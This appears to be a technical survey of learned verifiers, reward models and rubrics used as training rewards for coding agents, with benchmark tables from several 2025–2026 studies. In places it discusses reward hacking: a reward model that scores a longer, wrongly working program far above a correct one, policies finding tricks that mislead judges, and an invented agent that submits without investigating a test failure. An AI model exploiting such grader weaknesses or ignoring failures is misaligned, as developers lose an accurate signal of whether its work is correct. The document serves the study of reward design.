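Few pieces had outcome labels, so the researchers had OpenAI's o3 mark all of them for 24 features. These include signs of trouble in the agent's work, such as misreading the request or skipping tests, and in the user's reply, such as asking to undo a change. The critic, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to predict both the features and the outcome, so it could also learn from pieces without outcome labels.

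A critic trained only on SWE-Gym had an AUC of 0.45 for code survival and 0.48 for merges, no better than guessing. The best critic trained on real use reached 0.69 for survival, but that figure depends heavily on training that counted work as successful only if all of its code survived. When the threshold was at least half the code, the AUC was 0.54. A critic trained on survival without the 24 features reached 0.65.

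The best critic also beat random choice on SWE-bench Verified. Wang, Chen and colleagues collected eight attempts per task, four from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four from Claude Opus 4.5, and tested the critic on the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed. It chose a passing patch on 73.8% of these tasks, compared with 57.9% for random choice. Averaged over all 500 tasks, this is a gain of 4.7 percentage points.

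The critic trained only on SWE-Gym chose a passing patch on 45.6% of the mixed tasks, which is worse than chance. Its AUC on them was still 0.59, possibly because part of that AUC came from telling easy tasks from hard ones.

The 24 features seem to have made the critic less dependent on which model wrote the code. With four attempts per task, the survival critic without these features beat random choice by 7.0 points on Sonnet's attempts but did 8.1 points worse than random choice on Opus's. With the features, it beat random choice by 3.9 points on Sonnet's attempts and 2.6 points on Opus's.

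OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) describes using the critic while the agent is still working, so that a low score can stop the run or trigger a new attempt before the code reaches a reviewer. In a related benchmark test, the system accepted the first finished attempt that scored above 0.5. Wang, Chen and colleagues report that this beat random choice by 17.7 points with an average of 1.35 attempts. But under the same rule, the SWE-Gym critic, whose rankings were worse than chance, also had a 12.9-point gain, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the critic's judgment.

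They also used the critic to choose examples for fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter model that initially solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 46.2% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples and 47.8% after fine-tuning on examples the critic chose, six more tasks than it solved initially. Fine-tuning on examples whose code had survived in full raised the score to 50.4%.

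## What happens when a learned verifier joins the training reward?

A verifier that is good at picking patches can still fail as a training reward. *SWE-RM*, by a team from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen group, compares two early verifiers that were almost equally good at selection. Choosing among finished attempts with verifier A raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, and choosing with verifier B raised it by 4.5. But when the team used each verifier as a reward, the policy trained with A improved steadily, while the run with B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

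### Equal at selection, unequal in training

Selection depends only on the highest score in a group, whereas training uses every score. Suppose a policy makes six attempts at a task, three right and three wrong, and the verifier's score is the whole reward. The table gives invented scores from two verifiers and the group-relative advantages computed from them.

| Attempt | First verifier: score | Advantage | Second verifier: score | Advantage |
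|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | +1.29 | 0.9 | +1.24 |
| Right | 0.8 | +0.96 | 0.3 | −1.11 |
| Right | 0.7 | +0.64 | 0.2 | −1.51 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | −0.64 | 0.8 | +0.85 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.96 | 0.7 | +0.46 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | −1.29 | 0.6 | +0.07 |

Both verifiers select the first attempt, which is right. But training on the second verifier's scores would reinforce all three wrong attempts and discourage two of the right ones. The first verifier orders all nine right–wrong pairs correctly and the second only three, so their AUCs are 1 and 0.33.

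The gap between the real verifiers was smaller. A had an AUC of 0.764 in *SWE-RM* and B had 0.669, so A put about 24% of pairs in the wrong order and B about 33%. Their expected calibration errors were 0.077 and 0.210, a nearly threefold difference. (One sentence in the paper swaps the labels and blames A for the misleading scores, but the figures make clear that B was the worse verifier.)

The team concludes that a training reward needs both a high AUC and good calibration. A high AUC means fewer wrongly ordered pairs, which push the policy in the wrong direction. Calibration matters because, in basic policy-gradient training, the size of the reward sets the size of the update. If attempts scored 0.9 are right only 60% of the time, training reinforces them 50% more than it should.

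The team also argues that a perfectly calibrated verifier produces the same average update as a reward for true correctness. That can't hold in general, because such a verifier may give every attempt at a task the same score, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. AUC doesn't measure the size of the scores, and their size matters when a system adds them to a test result.

When the score is the only reward, group normalisation cancels any calibration error that scales all of a task's scores equally. The collapse therefore can't show how much calibration alone mattered. B was worse on both measures, and its training data also differed from A's in the ratio of right to wrong attempts, the models that produced the attempts and the tasks attempted.

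AUC also has a weakness here. The team computed it by pooling 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks, so two verifiers can have similar AUCs even if one is much better at ranking attempts at the same task. For attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, one of three test policies, the verifier that Pan and colleagues trained on SWE-Gym had an AUC of 0.776, and the team's final verifier had 0.783. But when each verifier selected among 32 attempts, the success rate was 51.2% with the first and 62.0% with the second, compared with 51.6% for a single attempt.

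### Training the verifier

The final verifier uses the YES-or-NO recipe and starts from Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. The team collected more than 400,000 trajectories from Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4, and about 100,000 of them were usable. It dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because their tests or descriptions are often faulty. This should make the labels cleaner, but it probably also removes some tasks that are merely hard.

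More data continued to improve calibration after it had almost stopped improving selection. Best-of-k results improved up to about 25,000 training examples and little after that, while the calibration error fell from 0.137 at 25,000 examples to 0.067 at 100,000. A developer who measured only selection might have stopped at 25,000. With fewer than 5,000 examples, selection could get worse as the number of candidates grew, because each extra candidate is another chance for a wrong patch to get an unusually high score and be selected.

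The ratio of right to wrong examples had a similar effect. The team varied this ratio while holding the total number of examples constant, and tested each verifier on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max.

| Right : wrong | Calibration error, Flash | Calibration error, Max | Best of 32, Flash | Best of 32, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
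| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

A 2:1 ratio of correct to incorrect attempts gave the lowest calibration error and the highest AUC for both policies. Selection hardly depended on the ratio, and for Max it was best at 1:4, where the calibration error was more than twice as high as at 2:1. A verifier trained on eight failures for every success may learn to predict failure too often, and so score Max too low, since Max solves 67% of tasks in one attempt. This can't be the full explanation, because 1:4 gave better calibration than 1:2. If it is part of the explanation, the best ratio depends on how often the policy succeeds, which changes during training. The team didn't try ratios above 2:1 because it had too few correct attempts.

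Length was a more basic obstacle, because many earlier verifiers could read at most 32,000 tokens and only 12.5% of the trajectories fit within that limit. At 128,000 tokens, 99.5% fit. A correct attempt that is too long to score can't be selected, and it has no usable reward in training. Raising the limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens increased the best-of-32 success rate from 67.4% to 73.0%. Doubling the limit again added 1.4 points even though almost every trajectory already fit, so either a higher limit also helps in some other way or some of these differences are noise.

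### The reward, case by case

The team adds the verifier's score s, between 0 and 1, to a base value that depends on the outcome:

reward = 1 + s if the patch resolves the issue

reward = s if the attempt finishes but fails

reward = −0.5 + s if the attempt is unfinished

Successes therefore earn between 1 and 2, finished failures between 0 and 1, and unfinished attempts between −0.5 and 0.5. A failure can never earn more than a success, but the two tie at 1 if the verifier gives the failure a perfect score and the success a zero.

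But an unfinished attempt can outrank a finished failure if its score is more than 0.5 higher. The table shows this in a group of four attempts that all fail.

| Attempt | Verifier's score | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished | 0.62 | 0.62 | +1.44 |
| Unfinished | 0.90 | 0.40 | +0.37 |
| Finished | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.61 |
| Finished | 0.08 | 0.08 | −1.19 |

With a test reward of 0 or 1, all four advantages would be zero. Here the verifier's scores alone determine how the finished attempts rank, and training even reinforces the unfinished one. That may be sensible if the unfinished attempt was close to a correct fix, but if its trajectory only sounded convincing, training reinforces the wrong behavior and no test result in the group corrects the mistake.

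The verifier also has considerable influence in mixed groups, because its weight is 1. The team used groups of 16, where the weight would have to be below 1/15 to guarantee that no failure gets a positive advantage. Suppose one attempt passes with a verifier score of 0.6, one fails with 0.9, and fourteen fail with 0.1. The pass gets an advantage of +3.39, but the failure that scored 0.9 also gets a positive advantage, +1.64. The verifier therefore has to be reliable on failures as well.

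### Four rewards compared

Starting from a Qwen3-30B-A3B model fine-tuned on agent trajectories, the team trained for about 100 steps with each of four rewards: the hybrid, the tests alone, the final verifier alone, and a poorly calibrated verifier alone. According to the team, the poorly calibrated verifier was as good as the final one at selection, but it had a lower AUC and worse calibration. It was a new verifier, separate from B, and was trained on only 5,000 examples.

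On SWE-bench Verified, the hybrid reward led to a success rate of 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. Its curve also rose faster and more smoothly. The verifier alone produced quicker early progress than the tests but weaker gains later, which the team attributes to errors in its scores. The paper shows these runs as curves and gives no final figures for the two that used a verifier alone. It does give all four results on three other sets of repository tasks and on Terminal-Bench, in percent:

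| Training reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Verifier alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Poorly calibrated verifier alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The damage from the poor verifier is too large and consistent to dismiss. The hybrid's advantage over tests is smaller, at 1.5 to 2.5 points here and 3 points on Verified (15 of 500 tasks). Each Verified result comes from one attempt per task, and the team reports no repeated training runs, whereas Cao and He ran their ExecuCritic comparison three times. The agreement across five benchmarks is reassuring, but it doesn't replace repeated training runs, because all five tested the same trained models and a lucky run would look good on all of them.

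Part of the gain could also come from the 0.5 penalty for unfinished attempts. The tests-only reward seems to have been a plain 1 or 0, so the hybrid run added both the verifier and the penalty. A run with the tests and the penalty, but no verifier, would separate their effects. The team also didn't try a smaller weight or a gate, and didn't combine the poor verifier with tests, so it is unknown whether the tests would have prevented the damage in the last row of the table.

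### Replacing the tests on contest problems

In *SWE-RM*, a learned verifier alone roughly matched the tests. *CODESCALER* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that a learned reward beats the tests for short, contest-style programs.

Earlier, *ACECODER* (2025) had found that training with a reward model could worsen results, and suggested reward hacking as the cause. Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B-Base with a test reward on DeepCoder, a collection of 24,000 contest problems with verified tests. From the programs it wrote after the first 100 training steps, they formed about 52,600 pairs, each with one program that passed every test and one that failed. They then trained a reward model to score the passing program higher. Under its training formula, a score difference of 2 means an 88% chance that the higher-scoring program is better. To prevent the policy from earning reward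 with good code for the wrong problem, they also included pairs in which the worse program solved a different problem.

When this model supplies the reward, code that doesn't parse or is scattered over several blocks gets 0. Valid code gets ln(1 + e^z), where z is the model's raw score. This value is always positive, so even badly rated valid code scores higher than invalid code. Zhu and colleagues also kept a penalty on the model being trained for drifting from its original version, because they found that it stabilised training.

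The table shows average success rates (%) across four programming benchmarks after training with each reward. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 24.96 and the 14-billion-parameter model scored 31.79.

| Training problems | 8B, tests | 8B, learned reward | 14B, tests | 14B, learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder (verified tests) | 37.01 | 38.56 | 39.12 | 43.35 |
| KodCode (generated tests) | 33.54 | 35.26 | 37.73 | 39.44 |
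| rStarCoder (generated tests) | 35.43 | 36.07 | 38.42 | 40.60 |

The learned reward came out ahead in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 4.2 points, but other reward models did not. On DeepCoder, the 8B model reached only 29.33 with a general-purpose reward model and 33.19 with the *ACECODER* reward model. Adding the safeguards to the general-purpose model raised its result to about 32.0, so most of the remaining difference comes from the pairs Zhu and colleagues used to train their reward model.

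Those pairs contain a lot of test information, which weakens the claim that the learned reward replaces tests. A full run with tests had to produce the labelled programs before the policy could train without tests, and for the DeepCoder comparison these programs were solutions to the same problems. The quality of the original tests also mattered. Zhu and colleagues built a second reward model from programs labelled by KodCode's weaker tests and used it to train on rStarCoder. The policy scored 28.19% on CodeContests and 11.58% on CodeForces, compared with 29.44% and 13.19% when trained directly on rStarCoder's tests. On LiveCodeBench, however, the policy trained with the second reward model scored half a point higher.

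On the generated datasets, the learned reward may do better mainly because it learned from DeepCoder's better tests. The generated tests can be very weak. One rStarCoder problem allows n up to 30, but its tests stop at 9, so a brute-force program passes although it would take far too long on larger inputs. This doesn't explain the gains on DeepCoder itself, where the tests are good. Zhu and colleagues attribute those gains to the finer-grained scores, which can distinguish attempts with the same test result, but they don't report repeated training runs.

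A learned reward also allows training on problems without tests. Adding 20,000 such problems to DeepCoder raised the 8B model's average from 38.56 to 39.60. With the general-purpose reward model, the same mixture led to a collapse in which answers became extremely long.

The successful reward model also tends to score longer programs higher. Its top-scored programs were on average 28% longer in groups where they were wrong than in groups where they were correct. One task is to count the swaps needed to move all the black balls in a row to the right. A correct program of 278 characters scored 3.9, while a program of 661 characters with a comment on almost every step scored 7.5, although it moves the black balls to the left. For a black ball followed by a white one, the correct program returns 1 and the other returns 0, so a single test would tell them apart. When Zhu and colleagues extended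 training from 250 to 650 steps, the reward and the success rate both continued to rise, so the bias toward length hadn't stopped the model from improving by then.

Xia, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *CodeRM-NT*, removed tests from the reward model's training as well. Their labels come from a tree search with a language model as judge. The search explores many possible programs and spends more effort on the promising ones. Compared with automatically generated tests, the resulting reward raised the averages of five policies over six benchmarks by 0.1 to 1.0 points, for example from 72.1% to 72.7% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking. Some individual results fell, including that model's score on the hard part of BigCodeBench, which dropped from 25.7% to 22.3%. Because the baseline used generated tests, these small gains don't show that the method can match verified tests.

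### Why a learned reward might work better on contest code

The difference in tasks is probably part of the explanation. A contest program is short and complete, so the reward model's input includes everything that determines whether it works. A repository patch can depend on thousands of lines that are missing from the verifier's input, and the agent's trajectory is full of its own claims. The reported AUCs of 0.879 for the contest reward model and about 0.77 for the final verifier in *SWE-RM* fit this explanation. But Zhu and colleagues measured the contest model's AUC on the same kind of training rollouts they had used to build it, so the comparison favors their model.

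The YES-or-NO recipe labels each attempt separately, so a verifier can do fairly well by learning which tasks are easy. Zhu and colleagues instead trained their verifier on pairs of programs for the same problem, the same kind of comparison that group-relative training makes. The verifier's raw scores aren't probabilities, so they can't be calibrated in the sense used in *SWE-RM*, yet training remained stable. This suggests that ranking attempts at the same task correctly may matter more than calibration when the learned score is the only reward.

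A verifier's errors should also matter more late in training, when the policy has stopped making obvious mistakes and its attempts no longer resemble the verifier's training data. That would explain the fast start and weak finish in *SWE-RM*. Zhu and colleagues' reward model was trained on programs from the later part of an earlier run with the same 8B model, which may have prepared it better for late attempts. However, the 14B model gained more from it, even though none of the programs in the training pairs came from that model. Zhu and colleagues also penalized the policy for drifting from the original model, which may have helped too, as *SWE-RM* used no such penalty.

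No experiment yet separates these explanations. *CODESCALER* has no run that adds the learned score to the test result, so it doesn't rule out that tests would help. In *SWE-RM*, adding test results to the verifier's score improved performance on all four of the other benchmarks, by 1.2 to 2.7 points.

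## What can a rubric check in a patch?

A learned verifier returns a single score, which doesn't show what is wrong with the patch. A score of 0.4 could mean the patch misses an edge case or merely that it is written in an unusual way. A rubric has separate criteria, so a developer can see which ones the patch failed and judge whether they were fair.

### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on questions in medicine and science, where no program can check the answer. For each question, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A judge marks each criterion as met or not, and

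reward = weight of the criteria met / weight of all criteria

An answer that meets an essential and an optional criterion but fails an important one earns 1.3 of 2.0 possible points, or 0.65. A test reward is a rubric reward with a single criterion, graded by a program rather than a judge.

After rubric training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.9% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. It scored 23.9% after training with a judge that gave one overall rating without a rubric. In the best rubric version, the judge read all the criteria and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up weighted scores. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as sometimes brittle but easier to interpret. They also found that a separate list of criteria for each question worked better than one generic list for every question.

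### A rubric written inside the repository

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, adapted the method to repository tasks. The team works at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Its method has four steps:

1. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository as it was before the fix. It can't see the official tests for the fix, the developers' patch or the later history.
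2. The agent writes criteria on four axes: file change (the edits are small and in the right place), alignment with the specification (the patch does what the issue asks), integrity (it doesn't weaken tests or make unrelated changes) and runtime (the code should behave correctly when it runs). Each criterion has a weight of 1, 2 or 3.
3. A judge, GPT-5, reads the issue and the patch and marks each criterion 1 or 0. It doesn't run the code or see the trajectory, so the coding agent's claims of success can't influence it.
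4. The score is the weighted share of criteria met.

One of the team's examples is a bug in matplotlib. The library crashed when saving a figure with an inset (a small plot inside a larger one) in "tight" mode, which trims the margins. It crashed because the code that positions the inset received no renderer, the object that measures and draws the figure's parts. One attempted patch returns a box of size zero whenever the renderer is missing. This stops the crash and passes the tests, but it leaves the inset out of the layout calculation.

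The full rubric for this task has 22 criteria. The table shows shortened versions of five. The weights are invented, and the marks are based on the team's discussion of the patch.

| Criterion | Axis | Weight | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported crash no longer occurs | Specification | 3 | 1 |
| The fix works in tight mode | Specification | 3 | 0 |
| The inset keeps its position and size | Runtime | 3 | 0 |
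| The patch sets the `figure` attribute before measuring the inset | File change | 2 | 0 |
| The public function keeps its parameters | Integrity | 2 | 1 |

The patch meets criteria worth 5 of the 13 points, so it scores 0.38. A better patch might take a renderer from the parent figure and position the inset correctly. It would still fail the fourth criterion, which requires one particular way of fixing the bug, and would score 11/13, or 0.85.

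### How well the scores pick patches

Raghavendra and colleagues tested how well the rubrics could be used to select a successful attempt. Two open models each made 16 attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified, and each verifier chose one attempt. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Method of choosing | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6 | 49.0 |
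| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0 | 49.6 |
| Patch classifier | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Rubric | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

The rubric closed 63% and 56% of the gap between random and perfect choice, compared with 50% and 41% for the classifier. The classifier was GPT-5 prompted to estimate how likely the patch was to be right, not a verifier trained with the YES-or-NO recipe. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-32B did better when fine-tuned to write rubrics than when fine-tuned as a YES-or-NO classifier. But if GPT-5 still marked the criteria, as in the team's standard setup, the rubric method had help from a stronger model.

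The rubric scores had an AUC of 0.886 against the real tests, on attempts by Qwen3-32B. This figure appears to pool attempts at different tasks, which can inflate it. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) at the software company Faros AI removed that effect by comparing only patches for the same task. They used newer models to write and mark the rubrics, and scored 7,291 patches from 15 coding systems. The AUC averaged 0.826 across the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches, but was no better than chance on 9% of them.

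The rubric separated passing from failing patches much less clearly for strong systems. Passing patches from the weakest system scored 0.480 higher on average than failing ones, but for the strongest system the gap was only 0.062. Strong systems' failing patches more often pass some of the tests, so the gap may be smaller partly because those patches are better. Faulty tests could also contribute. But if a policy's failing patches come to score almost as high as its passing ones, the rubric does little to distinguish them.

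The scores may be more useful for ranking failed patches. Patches that passed none of the tests for the bug averaged 0.47, while those that passed some but not all averaged 0.72.

Raghavendra and colleagues did not train a policy on rubric scores, so none of this shows what happens in training. They left that to future work and named reward hacking as one of the difficulties.

### When the tests pass and the rubric score is low

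The matplotlib patch shows how a low score can reveal a fault that the tests miss. To see how common such cases are, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review rubric judgments on 100 tasks, using the official tests and the developers' patch as a guide. When a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, GPT-5 rated 54% of the rubric's criticisms useful, most often because the patch missed the root cause or an edge case. It rated the other 46% not useful, for reasons such as requiring a particular solution or repeating another criterion.

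These ratings show what kinds of objection occur, but they are weak evidence of how often the objections are right. GPT-5 had also marked the criteria, so if it misread a patch then, it could repeat the mistake when rating the objection. The team reports no human ratings for comparison. An objection rated useful also doesn't always mean the patch is wrong, because that category includes unrelated edits and performance risks. If the ratings are accurate, nearly half of the objections to these passing patches would lower a reward for no good reason.

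A rubric can also combine good and bad objections to the same patch. The task django-14122 is to stop Django from grouping database results by a model's default ordering. One patch also stops grouping by an ordering that the programmer requested explicitly, and the tests don't detect this regression. A criterion in the rubric by Gerek and colleagues covers it, and the patch scores 0.083, compared with 0.958 for the developers' patch. But most of that difference comes from other criteria, some of which prescribe the developers' mechanism or concern behaviour that the patch in fact preserves.

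The rubric can also be fairer than the tests. The issue for django-16667 reports a crash when a year is out of range. Thirteen of fifteen patches catch the error in the existing handler, and nine of these score 1.0 on the rubric. All fifteen fail because the tests require the text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions.

The worst error in the other direction is a patch for the astronomy library Astropy that scored 0.943 although a badly indented line prevents the code from importing. A simple syntax check would have caught the error, but the criteria and the judge both missed it, even though the line was in the text the judge read.

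### Who should write the criteria?

Gunjal and colleagues compared three sources of rubric criteria on the HealthBench questions. Training with criteria written by physicians led to a score of 34.8%. Criteria written by a model led to 35.9% when the model had seen a reference answer and 32.0% when it had not. The reference answer therefore mattered more than whether a human wrote the criteria.

For code, the developers' patch serves as the reference answer. It shows what a full fix involves, but a rubric author who sees it may turn the developers' choices into requirements. Gerek and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shi and colleagues in which a model that could see the fix wrote each rubric and human developers then revised it. The judge agreed less with human raters when it used the unrevised rubrics.

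Access to the repository helps a rubric author who can't see the fix. Without it, the success rate in the selection test by Raghavendra and colleagues fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 points for Qwen3-Coder. The rubric then did about as well as the patch classifier for Qwen3-32B, at 36.6%, and was still 2.6 points ahead for Qwen3-Coder.

Rubrics also work better when a more capable model writes them. Choosing among Qwen3-Coder's attempts with rubrics from the best frontier models gave success rates of about 54%, while rubrics from Qwen3-32B gave about 43%, only a few points above random choice. Part of this gap comes from formatting, since Qwen3-32B produced a readable rubric file for only 74.6% of tasks, and every patch scored 0 when the file was missing or invalid.

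### Criteria that demand too much or overlap

A rubric author with access to the repository can write more precise criteria, but these can rule out good solutions. For one SymPy task, an author without access wrote that the patch should target the code that handles relational operators and leave other operators alone. With access, the author named the method to add and the class to put it in. A judge can mark the second criterion without guessing, but a correct patch that makes the change elsewhere will fail it.

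The developers' own patches averaged 0.82 with the Claude Sonnet 4.5 rubrics, which gives a rough idea of the problem. Gerek and colleagues told the rubric author to include only criteria that any correct solution could meet, but the average was still 0.81, and 47 of the 500 patches scored below 0.5. Marks were lowest for file change. Some of the low marks may be deserved, since METR's maintainers also rejected some human patches, and others may be the judge's mistakes.

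The rubrics were also better at separating passing from failing patches when the passing patches resembled the developers' fix (AUC 0.872) than when they didn't (0.763). The model that wrote the rubrics was given the fix's length but not the fix itself, though it may have memorised the fix in training because the repositories are public.

Overlapping criteria also distort the score, because they can give one requirement a large influence even when no single criterion has a large weight. In the matplotlib example, the second and third criteria both fail because of the box of size zero, and the patch loses 6 of 13 points. If a single criterion with a weight of 3 covered both, the score would be 5/10, or 0.50, instead of 0.38. The full rubric has three criteria about setting the `figure` attribute, so a patch that gets its renderer another way could lose points three times.

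Separately written rubrics differ for all these reasons. Gerek and colleagues generated three rubrics for each of 100 tasks, and the same patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between rubrics. The variation between rubrics was about four times the variation between repeated markings with one rubric.

The order of the patches also changed, which matters in group-relative training, whereas an equal shift in every patch's score would not. Ignoring ties, the rank correlations imply that a new rubric reversed roughly one pair of patches in eight, even though the researchers had picked patches with widely spaced scores. Attempts by a single policy are likely to have closer scores, so a new rubric could reverse more pairs.

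### Judges that disagree

A judge is fairly consistent with itself. When GPT-5 marked the same criteria five times, its answer changed for only 2% of the criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9% of those written by Qwen3-32B. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. In the study by Gerek and colleagues, four patches for the task django-10914 made effectively the same change to a default setting and nothing else, yet three scored 0.76 and one scored 0.24. If these were four attempts in a training group, the policy would learn to avoid one copy of the same solution and repeat the others.

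Different judges disagree more. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark research reports against 931 criteria. The two judges gave the same mark 78.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53. Both judges ranked the three systems that wrote the reports in the same order, but only one judge's marks showed a statistically significant gap between the top two systems. The criteria for these reports may have left more room for interpretation than criteria for a patch.

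Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a separate call to the judge for each criterion, so that its score on one doesn't affect the next. They also let the judge answer "cannot assess". That option would suit patches, because a judge that sees only the changed lines often can't tell whether existing code elsewhere will still work. The developer then has to decide whether a criterion marked "cannot assess" counts as a failure or is left out of the total.

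### Equal totals for different patches

A weighted sum can give the same score to patches with different faults. Suppose a rubric for the matplotlib bug has three equally weighted criteria: the patch leaves unrelated files alone, the crash no longer occurs, and the inset keeps its position. A patch that meets the first two but misplaces the inset scores 2/3, and so does a patch that meets the last two but edits an unrelated file.

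Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, propose a method called Rubric Response Theory for separating such ties. It borrows a statistical model from educational testing, in which each exam question has a difficulty and a measure of how sharply it distinguishes strong students from weak ones. For a response of quality z,

probability of meeting a criterion = Φ(a × (z − b))

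b is the criterion's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when z = b. A small network predicts a and b from the text of the question and the criterion, and training updates it as the policy changes. The reward is the value of z that best fits all the marks, starting from the assumption that quality follows a normal curve around zero.

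If the three matplotlib criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 and a discrimination of 1 each, and the prior is standard normal, the patch that misplaces the inset gets 0.34 and the one with the unrelated edit gets 0.25. In this model, failing an easy criterion is stronger evidence of low quality than failing a hard one. That makes sense in an exam where every question tests the same ability, but a maintainer would probably prefer the second patch, which only needs one edit removed.

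The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. This is doubtful for patches, because Gerek and colleagues found that integrity marks alone separated passing from failing patches with an AUC of only 0.583, compared with 0.76 to 0.77 for each of the other axes. The method also assumes that marks are independent once the quality is known, so it would count three versions of one requirement as three pieces of evidence.

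The difficulty estimates separated 83.3% of the pairs that had met equal numbers of criteria on medical questions, and 39.3% on scientific questions. Averaged over four datasets, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on the weighted sum. Yazdani and colleagues ran each training condition only once and didn't test any code tasks. They measured success by the share of rubric criteria met, which can't show whether the answers improved in ways the rubrics don't cover.

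### Scoring readability

None of the four axes in Agentic Rubrics directly covers whether the code is easy to read or maintain. A rubric could include criteria for this, but readability is hard to reduce to yes-or-no questions. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trains reward models to score readability and maintainability directly, along with correctness, speed, memory use and security. The prompt specifies which of the five qualities to score, and the model outputs a single number without listing faults.

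The Themis training data include more than 350,000 pairs of better and worse code. Many come from GitHub commits in which a developer changed a single file for one purpose, such as style, and the later version counts as the better one. On test pairs for readability and maintainability, the largest Themis model scored the better version higher 87.6% of the time. The best non-Themis model scored 75.5%, and guessing would give 50%. The reward model that Zhu and colleagues trained for contest problems reached 73.5%, compared with 86.1% for a Themis model of the same size. Reward models that write their own rubrics performed particularly poorly across the benchmark, partly because scores written as text are too coarse to separate similar programs.

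Most of the readability test pairs come from commits collected in the same way as the training data, though from different repositories and later dates. A high score therefore shows that the model recognises the kind of change developers make when they tidy code, but not that the tidied code is easier to build on, which Patel and colleagues measured.

Paul and colleagues tested the models on pairs, on ranking finished programs and on code altered to mislead a judge, but didn't use the models to train a policy. The test on altered code matters most for training, because a policy may find similar tricks by itself. The largest model was right on 81–83% of the altered pairs, which test correctness rather than readability.

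Rubrics can cover how the agent works as well as the patch it produces. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), for example, has criteria for whether the agent stays within a reasonable number of steps and avoids repeating useless checks.

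## Can a rubric grade how an agent worked?

Two agents can submit the same patch after working in very different ways. As an invented example, suppose the DeepChem bug occurs because `set_shard()` doesn't update a separate record of the dataset's size. Both agents add the missing line and pass the test.

| Step | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the user's snippet and gets ten rows | Opens two unrelated files |
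| 2 | Finds that `get_shape()` reads a stored size | Guesses that `set_shard()` is at fault, but mistypes the edit |
| 3 | Updates the stored size in `set_shard()` | Repeats the edit correctly |
| 4 | Reruns the snippet and gets nine rows | Runs the whole test suite, which reports a failure |
| 5 | Runs the dataset tests, which pass | Submits without looking into the failure |
| 6 | Submits | |

The failure in attempt B happened to come from a missing package, so ignoring it did no harm. The two patches are identical, so both attempts earn a test reward of 1. The only reason to prefer attempt A is that its way of working should do better on other tasks, where the guess may be wrong or the failure may be real.

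Failed attempts have the same problem. If the agent in attempt A had made a mistake in its final edit, it would have earned 0, the same as an agent that never found the right file.

### Four ways to use a process score

A judge that reads the trajectory could tell these attempts apart. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) uses such a judge to filter training data. *SWE-TRACE* and *Orchard* (Peng, Yao et al., 2026) put a process score in the reward. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi et al., 2026) does too, but multiplies the score by a measure of how much the reasoning helps another model write the code.

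The last column of the table compares success rates after training with tests alone and after training with both tests and the process score. The first three rows are for SWE-bench Verified, and the last row is an average over four sets of short programming problems. The four projects used different models, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Work | What the judge sees | What it scores | Use of the score | Tests → tests and process |
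|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Issue, developers' patch, history, possible next steps | Workflow, information gained, strategy, errors | Filters training data | 36.6% → 42.6% |
| *SWE-TRACE* | Finished trajectory, rubric for the issue | Place and kind of edit, discipline, number of steps | Part of the reward | 61.1% → 63.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | Issue, trajectory with reasoning, developers' patch, names of official tests | The fix and the agent's own testing | Part of the reward | 69.1% → 69.7% |
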